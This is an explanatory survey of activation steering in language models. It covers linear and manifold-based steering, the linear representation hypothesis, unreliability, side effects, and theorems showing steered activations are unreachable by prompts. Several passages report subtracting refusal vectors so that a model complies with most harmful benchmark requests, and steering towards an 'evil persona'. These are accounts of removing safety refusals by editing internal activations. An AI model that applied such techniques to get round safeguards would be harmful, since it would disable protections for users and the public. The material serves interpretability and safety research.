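# Steering and Probing Language Models Along Curved Activation Manifolds

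## Steering vectors, manifolds and the straight-line assumption

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by editing the numbers it computes between input and output, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. In a language model, the experimenter usually works out a list of numbers that represents some property of text, such as a cheerful tone or a refusal to answer, and adds it to the model's internal state at one layer. The output then tends to shift towards that property. Researchers have used this method to change sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness and sycophancy, among other things.

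Steering is unreliable, and adding too large a vector ruins the generated text. One proposed explanation is that adding the same vector for every input treats the space of internal states as flat. If the states that a model produces on ordinary text lie along curves or in separate clusters, moving in a straight line may carry the model into a state that no text would produce and that its training never covered. Several groups have built new steering methods on this idea, but it is still unclear how far it explains these problems.

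### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. This space has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2 XL, an older model common in early steering work, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in many experiments on curved steering.

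*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how these vectors build up. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that depends only on which token it is. Every layer takes a linear projection of the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and later layers get information from earlier ones through it.

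Steering seems natural in this design because the layers already pass information along by adding vectors to a shared sum, and a steering vector takes the same form as a layer's output. But this additive structure doesn't restrict which sums occur in practice, so the activations can still cluster along a curve.

### Adding a vector

Linear steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer and position with

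h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The vector v is the same for every input.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They computed v from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", by recording the model's activations for each at one layer and subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added a scaled copy of v, the model continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with declarations of affection. With a similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, GPT-2 XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

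A single pair is noisy, since two prompts differ in many ways besides the one that matters. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one that matches the behaviour of interest and one that matches its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference in activations at the answer letter:

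v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two versions of question i and N is the number of questions. At run time they added v at every token position after the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Larger multipliers degraded open-ended text, so they kept α within a modest range. The recipe has hardly changed since: *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) defines its vector and its update in the same way.

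The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the vector v runs from the centroid (the mean) of the negative examples to the centroid of the positive ones. Adding v with α = 1 moves the negative centroid exactly onto the positive one. Any other activation h moves to h + v, which has the same offset from the positive centroid as h had from the negative one. Every input therefore lands among natural activations if the positive examples form a shifted copy of the negative cloud, but this is not guaranteed if the two clouds differ in shape or orientation.

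Some experiments replace the model's activation instead of adding a vector to it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) replace it with a point on the line between two centroids, (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, with t running from 0 to 1. For an input that starts at h₀, this is equivalent to adding v = h₁ − h₀ with strength t. Ordinary steering has no set endpoint, but here both ends of the path are centroids of real activations, so the experiment tests what happens between them.

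### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually justify using one direction everywhere by appealing to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrase entered wide use after a 2022 paper on toy models. The survey counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

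In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out that people mean at least three things by this hypothesis. One is that the differences between matched words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all point in the same direction. Another is that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can measure a concept. The third, which is the one that matters for steering, is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

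They also proved a result that shows why one vector could serve every context. At the last layer, a language model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the vector for the context and γ(y) is a vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Adding cv to the context vector λ changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). This change doesn't depend on λ, so it is the same whatever text came before. If v is at right angles to the difference between French and English words, the odds of "roi" against "king" don't change. The same argument applies to any pair of concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language.

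The result is clean, but it covers less than steering practice needs. As Lee and colleagues note, theorems of this kind apply only to the last layer, while the most effective steering usually happens in the middle of the network (around layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 model that Panickssery and colleagues tested). Everything between there and the output is nonlinear. The theorem also compares only the two words of a pair and leaves open how much probability the pair keeps against the rest of the vocabulary. The odds of "queen" over "king" could therefore rise as predicted while most of the probability shifts to nonsense. Finally, c can be any number, so λ + cv need not be a vector that any text would produce.

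Steering one concept without affecting others can be impossible even in a perfectly flat space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a small example. Three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles to one another in two dimensions, so pushing on one must move at least one of the others. The same problem arises in a model with more concepts than dimensions.

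The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset it applies to, and they observe that many papers that use steering vectors assume linearity without testing it in the setting they study.

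The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that a model represents the days of the week as a circle. A circle lies within a plane, which is a flat subspace, so the representation is linear in one sense, but no single direction captures it. This complicates steering, because knowing the right plane doesn't determine which way to move within it.

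### Manifolds, lengths and shortest paths

A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, whatever its overall shape. For example, a loop of thread in a room has an ambient dimension of three, because the room has three dimensions, and an intrinsic dimension of one, because one number is enough to give a position along the thread. The weekday representations in Llama 3.1 8B have an ambient dimension of 4,096 and, if they lie on a circle, an intrinsic dimension of one.

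An activation manifold is a low-dimensional, possibly curved set near which a model's natural activations lie. Natural activations are those the model produces from text without intervention. In practice, the manifold is always a fit to a finite sample. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) use a few hundred distinct facts per task, each in about 21 paraphrases. They explicitly do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, only that a useful approximation does.

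The tangent space at a point on a manifold is the flat space that best matches the manifold near that point. For a circle, it is the line that touches the circle there. If the circle has radius 1, moving 0.1 along the tangent leads to a point 1.005 from the centre, barely off the circle, while moving 1 leads to a point 1.41 from the centre. Straight lines approximate curves well over short distances, which is one reason gentle steering might do little harm even in a curved space.

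To speak of shortest paths one needs a rule for length. A Riemannian metric is such a rule, and it can vary from place to place. It assigns to each point h a matrix G(h), and the length of a path π is

L(π) = ∫₀¹ √( π̇(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π̇(t) ) dt

Here π(t) is the position at time t, as t runs from 0 to 1, and π̇(t) is the velocity. The square root gives the speed under the metric G, and integrating it over t gives the path's length L. When G is the identity matrix everywhere, L is ordinary length. When G is four times the identity in some region, each step there counts as twice its ordinary length. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under the chosen metric. With the ordinary metric it is a straight line, so linear steering already uses a flat geometry. If the metric makes steps through empty regions longer, geodesics bend around those regions.

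Lengths and angles in activation space depend on a choice of metric. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the common formulations of the linear hypothesis do not require lengths or angles, although much of the evidence offered for them (cosines, norms, sizes of intervention) does. The paper also distinguishes steering vectors from probes. If all activations are rewritten in new coordinates by multiplying them by an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, times w) to give the same readings. Both are stored as lists of the same length, so it is easy to use a probe's weights as a steering vector, but doing so assumes a metric. Whether an activation is "off-manifold" also depends on the measure. It may be far from natural activations in ordinary distance,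 improbable under a fitted density, or the cause of outputs that the model never gives unprompted, and these measures need not agree.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, in order, on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so the angle between Monday and Thursday, which are three steps apart, is about 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on this circle is cos(θ/2) from the centre, where θ is the angle between them. For Monday and Thursday, that distance is cos(77.1°), or about 0.22. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, linear steering therefore puts the activation near the centre of the circle, where no natural activation lies. The path along the arc instead goes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

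| Steps between the days | Straight-line length | Length along the circle | Distance of the straight path's midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 0.22 |

The two paths nearly coincide between neighbouring days but diverge quickly as the days get further apart. The straight path is always shorter under the flat metric. But if a different metric counted each unit through the interior as more than about 1.38 units along the circle (the ratio of 2.69 to 1.95), the route through Tuesday and Wednesday would be shorter.

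A path between two chosen days is the favourable case for linear steering, because both of its ends are natural. But a steering vector has to work for every input, and no fixed vector can produce the same step around a circle from every starting point. Adding the vector from Monday to Thursday, intended as "three days later", to Saturday should give Tuesday. Instead it gives a point 2.19 from the centre, more than twice the radius of the circle, and the nearest day is Friday. Averaging over examples, which helped with noise, makes this worse. Over all seven starting days, the mean difference for "three days later" is exactly zero, because the starting points and the end points are the same seven points.

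The example favours the curved path by assuming that the arcs between days mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) calls this the continuous manifold assumption and presents evidence against it for weekdays. Activations collected from natural text form seven clusters, with none on the arcs between them. If only the seven points are natural, both paths cross empty space, and the curved path only stays closer to the days. In the idealised circle, it is never more than 0.45 from the nearest day, whereas the straight path from Monday to Thursday gets as far as 0.81 away.

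### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for curved steering often conflate three claims: that natural activations lie on a curved manifold, that steering in a straight line moves activations off it, and that moving off it causes steering's failures. Each claim could be true even if the next were false.

Researchers can study the shape of natural activations without steering the model, and that shape varies by concept. Lee and colleagues reviewed work in which researchers reported straight directions for sentiment, truthfulness and latitude, circles for weekdays and months, and spirals for numbers in addition problems. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire's plain-language account of the work by Wurgaft and colleagues, acknowledges that straight steering succeeds when the concept itself lies on a straight line.

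Whether a push leaves the manifold of natural activations depends on where h + αv lands, which curvature alone does not determine. A push from one weekday to the next stays close to the weekday circle throughout. Even when a concept lies on a straight segment, a large enough α pushes the activation past the end of the segment and off the manifold.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Wurgaft and colleagues take their results to suggest that linear steering causes brittleness, incoherence and off-target effects because it assumes a flat geometry when the real one is curved. Their language-model experiments use tasks such as weekday arithmetic, where the concept has a known shape and the answer is a single token, and they list refusal and sycophancy among the cases still to test. Other problems could also explain the failures. A vector computed from badly matched examples points the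 wrong way in any geometry, and crowded concepts interfere with one another even in a flat space. An activation may also lie far from every natural one without doing damage, if it departs in directions that barely affect the later layers. A convincing test would have to vary the distance from the manifold while keeping the intended change in behaviour the same.

The proposed remedies differ mainly in where they get their geometry. Some derive it from the activations, by fitting a curve through class centroids, finding clusters, or training a generative model on natural activations. Others derive it from the outputs, using a pullback metric that measures a step in activation space by how much it changes the model's predictions. Rotation methods set part of the geometry in advance by keeping the activation's length fixed. The source of the geometry also determines what the experimenter has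 to specify beforehand. The fitted curves of Wurgaft and colleagues need a label for every example, an order for the labels, and a decision about whether the sequence closes into a loop. Oozeer and colleagues need none of these, but they do need a short list of words, such as the names of the seven days, over which to compare the model's outputs.

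## Steering failures and side effects that need explaining

The same steering vector can work on some inputs, have no effect on others, and move others in the opposite direction. Vectors also transfer poorly to new prompts, change behaviours they weren't meant to change, and degrade the text at high strength. These failures may have different causes. Activations leaving the manifold might explain why strong steering degrades text without explaining why mild steering makes a model less sycophantic on one question and more so on the next.

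Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists possible causes of unreliable steering. The push may take the activation off the manifold, or the direction may be entangled with other concepts. A given strength may suit some inputs and not others. The direction a concept needs may change with the context, or the concept may be too complicated for any constant vector. A simpler possibility is that a good direction exists but was not recovered from the examples.

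Curvature can make steering fail without taking activations far from natural ones. On the idealised weekday circle, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is meant as "one day later", but adding it to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday. The day moves backwards because no single direction means "later" all the way around the circle. The point is only 0.39 from Thursday, which is less than the 0.45 between a day and the midpoint of the arc to its neighbour, so an experimenter who checked only the distance to the nearest natural activation would see nothing unusual.

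### Inputs that move the wrong way

Braun tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun computed a steering vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured the difference between the logit (a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities) of the answer that matches the behaviour and the logit of the other answer, which increases when the vector works.

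Steering lowered the difference on about a third of the inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours, the difference rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on the prompt format used to build the vector, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, as one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

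Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be reliable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it. The other is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the line through their means:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s⁺² + s⁻²))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean positions of the two groups on that line and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. Higher values of either went with larger effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way.

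Even for the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences agreed only modestly in direction. They were about twice as long as their average for these behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. A typical difference would then be about 60 degrees from the steering vector for the first group and more than 75 degrees for the second.

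The lengths of the individual differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable behaviours, so Braun concludes that the main problem is direction, not magnitude. This tests strength only indirectly, because the distance between two versions of a question need not equal the steering strength needed to change the model's answer. Trying many strengths on each input would test it more directly. An input that moved the wrong way would point to a strength problem if it moved the right way at another strength, and to a direction problem if it never did.

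Too few examples can't be the main cause either, because for most behaviours about 150 pairs gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs. Braun also built vectors from seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across formats, yet no format was clearly best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun takes this to mean that steering is limited by the behaviour's representation rather than the prompt's wording.

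A better direction might still exist for the hard behaviours, but Braun's evidence for one is weak. Braun found that a linear classifier could separate their positive and negative activations almost completely, even where the two groups overlapped along the steering vector. However, Braun fitted the classifier to the same 1,000 activations used to measure the separation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split 1,000 points into any two groups.

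A broader study favours the idea that poor vectors are bad estimates. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, steered six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets and compared the results with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here v is the steering vector, and the denominator adds up the variance of the positive and negative activations over all dimensions. The ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76. In synthetic data with a known true direction, it also correlated with how well the computed vector matched that direction (rank correlation 0.91). But the synthetic data was built to contain one true direction, so this result can't be used to distinguish a badly estimated direction from a concept that has no true direction.

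Bhattarai and Alhanai also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the differences between positive and negative activations, but it predicted steerability poorly (r between 0.16 and 0.39, depending on the model). This weak correlation isn't evidence against curvature, since a line and a circle both have an intrinsic dimension of one. Both studies are correlational, and neither tested whether inputs that moved the wrong way had landed further from natural activations than the rest, as the off-manifold explanation predicts. If the concept instead has no single direction, it should be possible to sort the inputs into groups and find a separate vector that works within each. If the steering vector was poorly estimated, a vector computed from better examples should improve steering for inputs in general.

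### Loss of fluency at high strength

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, measured how text breaks down as steering strength increases. They built refusal vectors from several public collections of safety examples. Each vector runs from the mean activation of 128 requests that received a helpful answer to the mean of 128 that received a refusal. Adding it should make a model refuse, and subtracting it should make the model comply. They scaled every vector to the same length before applying it at layer 16 of Tülu-3-8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

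Without steering, Tülu complied with 3% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. When the researchers subtracted a single vector built from all their examples, compliance rose to 79% at strength 6 and 91% at strength 8, then fell to 26% at strength 12. None of the replies degenerated (repeated themselves or ended in a loop) at strength 6, but 27% did at 8, 78% at 10 and all at 12.

Vectors from different collections did very different amounts of damage at the same strength. The table shows results at strength 8, with the vector added for harmless prompts (from the XSTest benchmark) and subtracted for harmful ones.

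| Source of the vector | Harmless prompts refused | Degenerate replies to harmless prompts | Harmful prompts complied with | Degenerate replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 100% | 98% | 88% | 18% |
| WildJailbreak | 100% | 88% | 90% | 50% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 94% | 33% | 72% | 3% |
| HH-RLHF | 100% | 9% | 87% | 13% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 100% | 1% | 38% | 8% |
| Random direction | 23% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

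The vectors from WildGuardMix and Do-Not-Answer both made Tülu refuse every harmless prompt, but one ruined nearly all the replies and the other almost none. At strength 4, each made the model refuse 97% or 98% of the prompts without producing any degenerate text. So neither the step length nor the size of the intended effect explains the damage.

The step in the random direction did little harm, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the off-manifold explanation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has on average only about 2.4% of its squared length inside any given 100-dimensional subspace. If natural activations lie near a low-dimensional set, nearly all of a random step therefore leads away from it. Ordinary distance from the manifold is a poor guide to damage here, so the explanation needs a measure that gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the later layers.

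Excessive strength alone explains much of the damage. A step of strength 8 was 1.8 to 3.9 times as long as the original gap between the refusal and compliance means, depending on the vector. On XSTest, the typical prompt needed only strength 3. When strength was chosen separately for each prompt, the WildGuardMix vector produced the intended response without degeneration on 99% of prompts across five benchmarks, the best result of any collection. At strength 8, the same vector ruined 98% of the replies, but the judge model classed every one as a refusal, even though it had a category for incoherent output. Many were probably refusals that kept repeating, which looks more like too much of the intended behaviour than incoherence.

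It is hard to tell whether steering damages text because the step is too strong or because it leaves the manifold, since a longer step usually also moves activations further from natural ones. One could compare two vectors, such as those from WildGuardMix and Do-Not-Answer, at a strength where both produce refusals but only one damages the text. If the damaging vector moves activations further from natural ones, by a measure chosen in advance, that supports the off-manifold explanation. If the distances are equal, the damaging vector more likely changes something besides refusal. One could also move the steered activation back towards natural ones and check whether fluency returns while the refusal remains. Methods that correct steered activations with a generative model try this, with some gains in fluency.

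Bad examples can also make a vector fail on a behaviour that other vectors control well. Bodin and colleagues tried a vector computed from activations at the answer letter of multiple-choice refusal questions, following the method of Panickssery and colleagues. It produced the intended response for only 17% of prompts, and for 54% the output degenerated before the response changed. Refusal in Tülu clearly has a usable direction, so the lack of one cannot explain this failure.

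Another steering failure came from selecting examples by a score meant to detect whether a model had trained on them. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, selection by one such score gave the two classes different mixes of sources. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the 128 refusals but 74 of the 128 helpful answers, so the resulting vector partly measured the difference between datasets. With this vector, outputs degenerated before the behavior changed on 41% of prompts, compared with about 3% for the vector from all the examples.

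These results weaken Braun's argument that better training data wouldn't help. Braun changed the format but kept the same questions, so any flaw in the questions would have remained in all seven vectors. When Bodin and colleagues changed the questions, the results changed a great deal.

### Poor transfer to new prompts

Braun recounts experiments from 2024 that tested whether steering transfers to different prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, some encouraging the behaviour and some discouraging it. Steering had less effect on these prompts than on prompts like those that produced the vector. It transferred best where the model already showed the behaviour without steering.

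In Braun's comparison of formats, vectors built with instructions or worked examples did about as well on plain questions as vectors built from plain questions, so a change of format need not ruin a vector's average performance. But the individual inputs that responded often differed between formats, and responses were negatively correlated for some pairs of formats, so vectors with similar averages can fail on different inputs.

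A steering vector may fail on new prompts because they start from different activations, and the same push now ends outside the region of natural activations. The concept's direction may also change with context, or the original vector may have captured an accidental feature of its training prompts. Computing a new vector on the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If the new vector points in a different direction and works, while the old one still works on the old prompts, the direction probably depends on context. If the new vector also works better on the old prompts, the first estimate was poor. If the two vectors point the same way and both fail, the cause is more likely the steering strength or where the steered activations end up.

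### Changes in other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects most broadly, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, from concision and empathy to refusal, and tried to steer each one in three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). In each model, between 47 and 52 of the steering vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, which ranged from coding requests to borderline harmful questions, and sampled four replies each time. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They defined a side effect as the change in another behaviour's score over the range of strengths.

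Steering strengths were limited to a range in which the text stayed fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to the unsteered model, could be at most 20% higher than that of normal text, and it could not be too repetitive. Even so, between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, where a vector for making the model explain policies clearly also made it show more initiative. In a small control, random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

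Researchers often check for side effects by taking the cosine between two steering vectors. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is being steered, which a cosine can't capture because it is symmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

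Ong and colleagues instead forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector for i and rⱼ is a linear probe that reads j from activations four or five layers later. The matrix W predicts those later activations from the ones at the steered layer. They fitted both W and the probes to ordinary, unsteered replies. Unlike a cosine between two steering vectors, this product doesn't depend on a choice of metric, the problem that Yao and colleagues raised.

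The method predicted the sign of side effects better than their size. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its rankings of effects had average correlations of only 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, though raw cosines did worse in every comparison. Size depended more on the behaviour being measured, which alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation, than on the behaviour being steered, which explained 5% to 15%. The largest side effects were easier to identify from which behaviours tend to react than from the method's forecasts.

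Much of this favours entanglement over the off-manifold explanation. The side effects appeared while the text was still fluent, and they grew roughly in proportion to steering strength, with only mild curvature. A linear map fitted to natural activations also predicted many of their signs, which would be surprising if steering had produced activations wholly unlike natural ones. But fluent text doesn't guarantee natural activations. A single pattern, running from terse replies to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. In unsteered replies, the strongest pattern accounted for only about 9% to 10%. Steering thus makes behaviours vary together in a way they rarely do in ordinary text. This might come from leaving the manifold or from a component that all the steering vectors share.

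The two explanations predict different side effects at low steering strength. Entanglement should produce side effects in proportion to the strength, even when it is small, whereas off-manifold effects should stay small until the activation leaves the natural region and then grow quickly. The stronger test is again to vary only the distance from the manifold. Side effects that persist close to natural activations are probably due to entanglement, while those that disappear there may come from leaving the manifold.

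## Mathematical arguments that adding a vector leaves the natural activations

If natural activations lie on a curved surface, elementary geometry gives the distance by which a straight step misses it. Suppose the surface is a sphere of radius R, and steering moves an activation a distance s along the tangent. The radius and the step are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the steered activation ends up √(R² + s²) from the centre. Its distance from the sphere is

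√(R² + s²) − R ≈ s²/(2R)

where the approximation holds when s is much smaller than R. With R = 10, a step of 2 misses the sphere by about 0.2 and a step of 10 by about 4.1. The second step is five times as long, but it misses by about 21 times as much, so small steps can be safe where large ones are not.

A steering vector may not point along the tangent, and any part of it that points straight out of the surface adds its full length to the distance from the surface. A step of 2 that tilts outwards by 30 degrees ends 1.14 from the surface. A vector between two points on the sphere stays closer than a tangent vector does, because it cuts through the inside and returns to the surface. If the vector has length 10, no point along it is more than 1.34 from the sphere. But, as on the weekday circle, the same vector may not end on the surface when it starts from another point.

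Simulations in *Curveball Steering* (2026) show a similar pattern on synthetic manifolds with adjustable curvature. Linear steering moved points further from the local tangent space as curvature or steering strength increased, and it degraded sharply beyond a curvature of about 8, on a scale from 0.1 to 20. Because the curvature was built into the data, these simulations don't measure how curved a language model's activations are. The bound also doesn't determine what distance counts as far. Natural activations scatter around any fitted surface, so a distance of 0.2 from the surface matters little if the typical scatter is 0.5.

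### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt can produce a given steered activation. The proof extends a result from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost surely give different activations.

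The theorems assume that the network is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Common smooth components such as the GELU activation function are real-analytic. The theorems also assume that the initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps.

The proofs study the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt:

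g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v)‖²

Θ stands for the network's parameters, r and r′ for the activations on the two prompts, and v for the steering vector. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, where a random draw has probability zero of landing. Finding one setting of the parameters where g is not zero is therefore enough to show that a coincidence has probability zero. This still holds after training, because a gradient step cannot map a region with volume into a set with no volume. The prompts can be listed one by one, so the result for each pair of prompts extends to all pairs at once.

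For a random steering vector v, the example is easy to find, because setting v to zero turns g into the function that Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown is not zero everywhere.

The proof is harder for a difference-of-means vector, because the vector depends on the same parameters as the activations and might vary with them so that the steered activation still matches a natural one. Mishra and colleagues therefore constructed parameter settings by hand. In one, they set everything to zero except the vectors that encode token position, so that each activation depends only on its position. A steered activation could then match a natural one only if every positive example had one particular length and every negative example another. They rule this out by assuming that the examples vary in length and that no position holds the same token throughout a class. Prompts for chat models usually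 break the second condition, because they all start with the same special token. The theorem probably still holds, since the construction that uses this condition most directly only needs to exclude sets where every positive example ends in one particular token and every negative example in another.

The last theorem covers an adversarial vector, chosen so that adding it to one prompt's activation gives exactly another prompt's activation. The activations then match at that position, but almost surely not at the next token, where the same vector would have to equal a different difference between the two prompts' activations.

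Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one vector that suppressed refusals and another that induced an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but no token matched the steered activations, even at the first position. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt. At the first position, a steered activation is the natural one plus the scaled vector, so when the original token is the nearest match, the remaining gap is the length of that vector. The search confirms that steering did not produce another token's activation, but it gives little indication of whether the gap is large compared with the distances between natural activations.

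In another experiment, they put examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model began to comply without steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Similar behaviour can therefore come from different internal states, and prompting may be able to produce the behaviour that a steered activation causes even if it cannot produce that activation.

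### Unreachable, improbable and mishandled

An activation is unreachable if no prompt produces exactly that vector. It is improbable if it lies where natural activations are rare, and mishandled if the later layers turn it into bad output. The theorems prove only that steered activations are unreachable, which is by far the weakest of these properties.

Prompts form a countable set, while activation space is continuous, so almost every point in the space is unreachable, including points right next to natural activations. An unreachable activation is therefore not necessarily unusual. The theorem for random vectors holds even for a vector a millionth as long, whose effect on the output would be negligible. The proofs don't use curvature either. Moving activations along a perfectly fitted curve would also produce unreachable ones, except by coincidence, so the result gives no reason to prefer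 curved steering.

Distinct activations can also be very close together. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical pair. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was only 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.129 apart in the middle of the network. A prompt of random tokens produces an activation that is reachable by definition but may be unlike any that ordinary text produces.

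The gap exists because prompts are discrete, not because the layers are limited in what they can output. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a GPT-style transformer can produce any set of activations if its inputs may be arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings. Roughly, each layer computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales the input x to a standard size. This keeps the second term bounded however large x is, and a continuous function of this form reaches every point.

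An unreachable activation can still have the same effect as a prompt, at least locally. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of one value vector per token. Suppose an existing token has weight a and value u, and an extra prompt token would have weight b and value w. A single token with weight a + b and value (au + bw)/(a + b) would contribute the same as the two together. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that a steering vector can produce such a token if some change to the activation alters its weight without altering its value. The same vector works at other positions whose activations differ only in certain directions. For other activations, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from those for which the vector works. The proof covers attention at one layer with the rest of the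 context held fixed, and ordinary steering vectors are not built this way. Still, it shows that a steered activation can have much the same effect on a later layer as a natural one.

A model can also mishandle a steered activation for reasons unrelated to where natural activations lie. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measures how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes in the steering vector. It uses the second derivatives, with respect to the vector, of a loss that is low when the model's first token shows the intended behaviour. These derivatives describe the curvature of the loss, not of the set of activations. In a few "sharp" directions, the later layers amplify a small change in the vector into a large change in output, and the effect varies from input to input.

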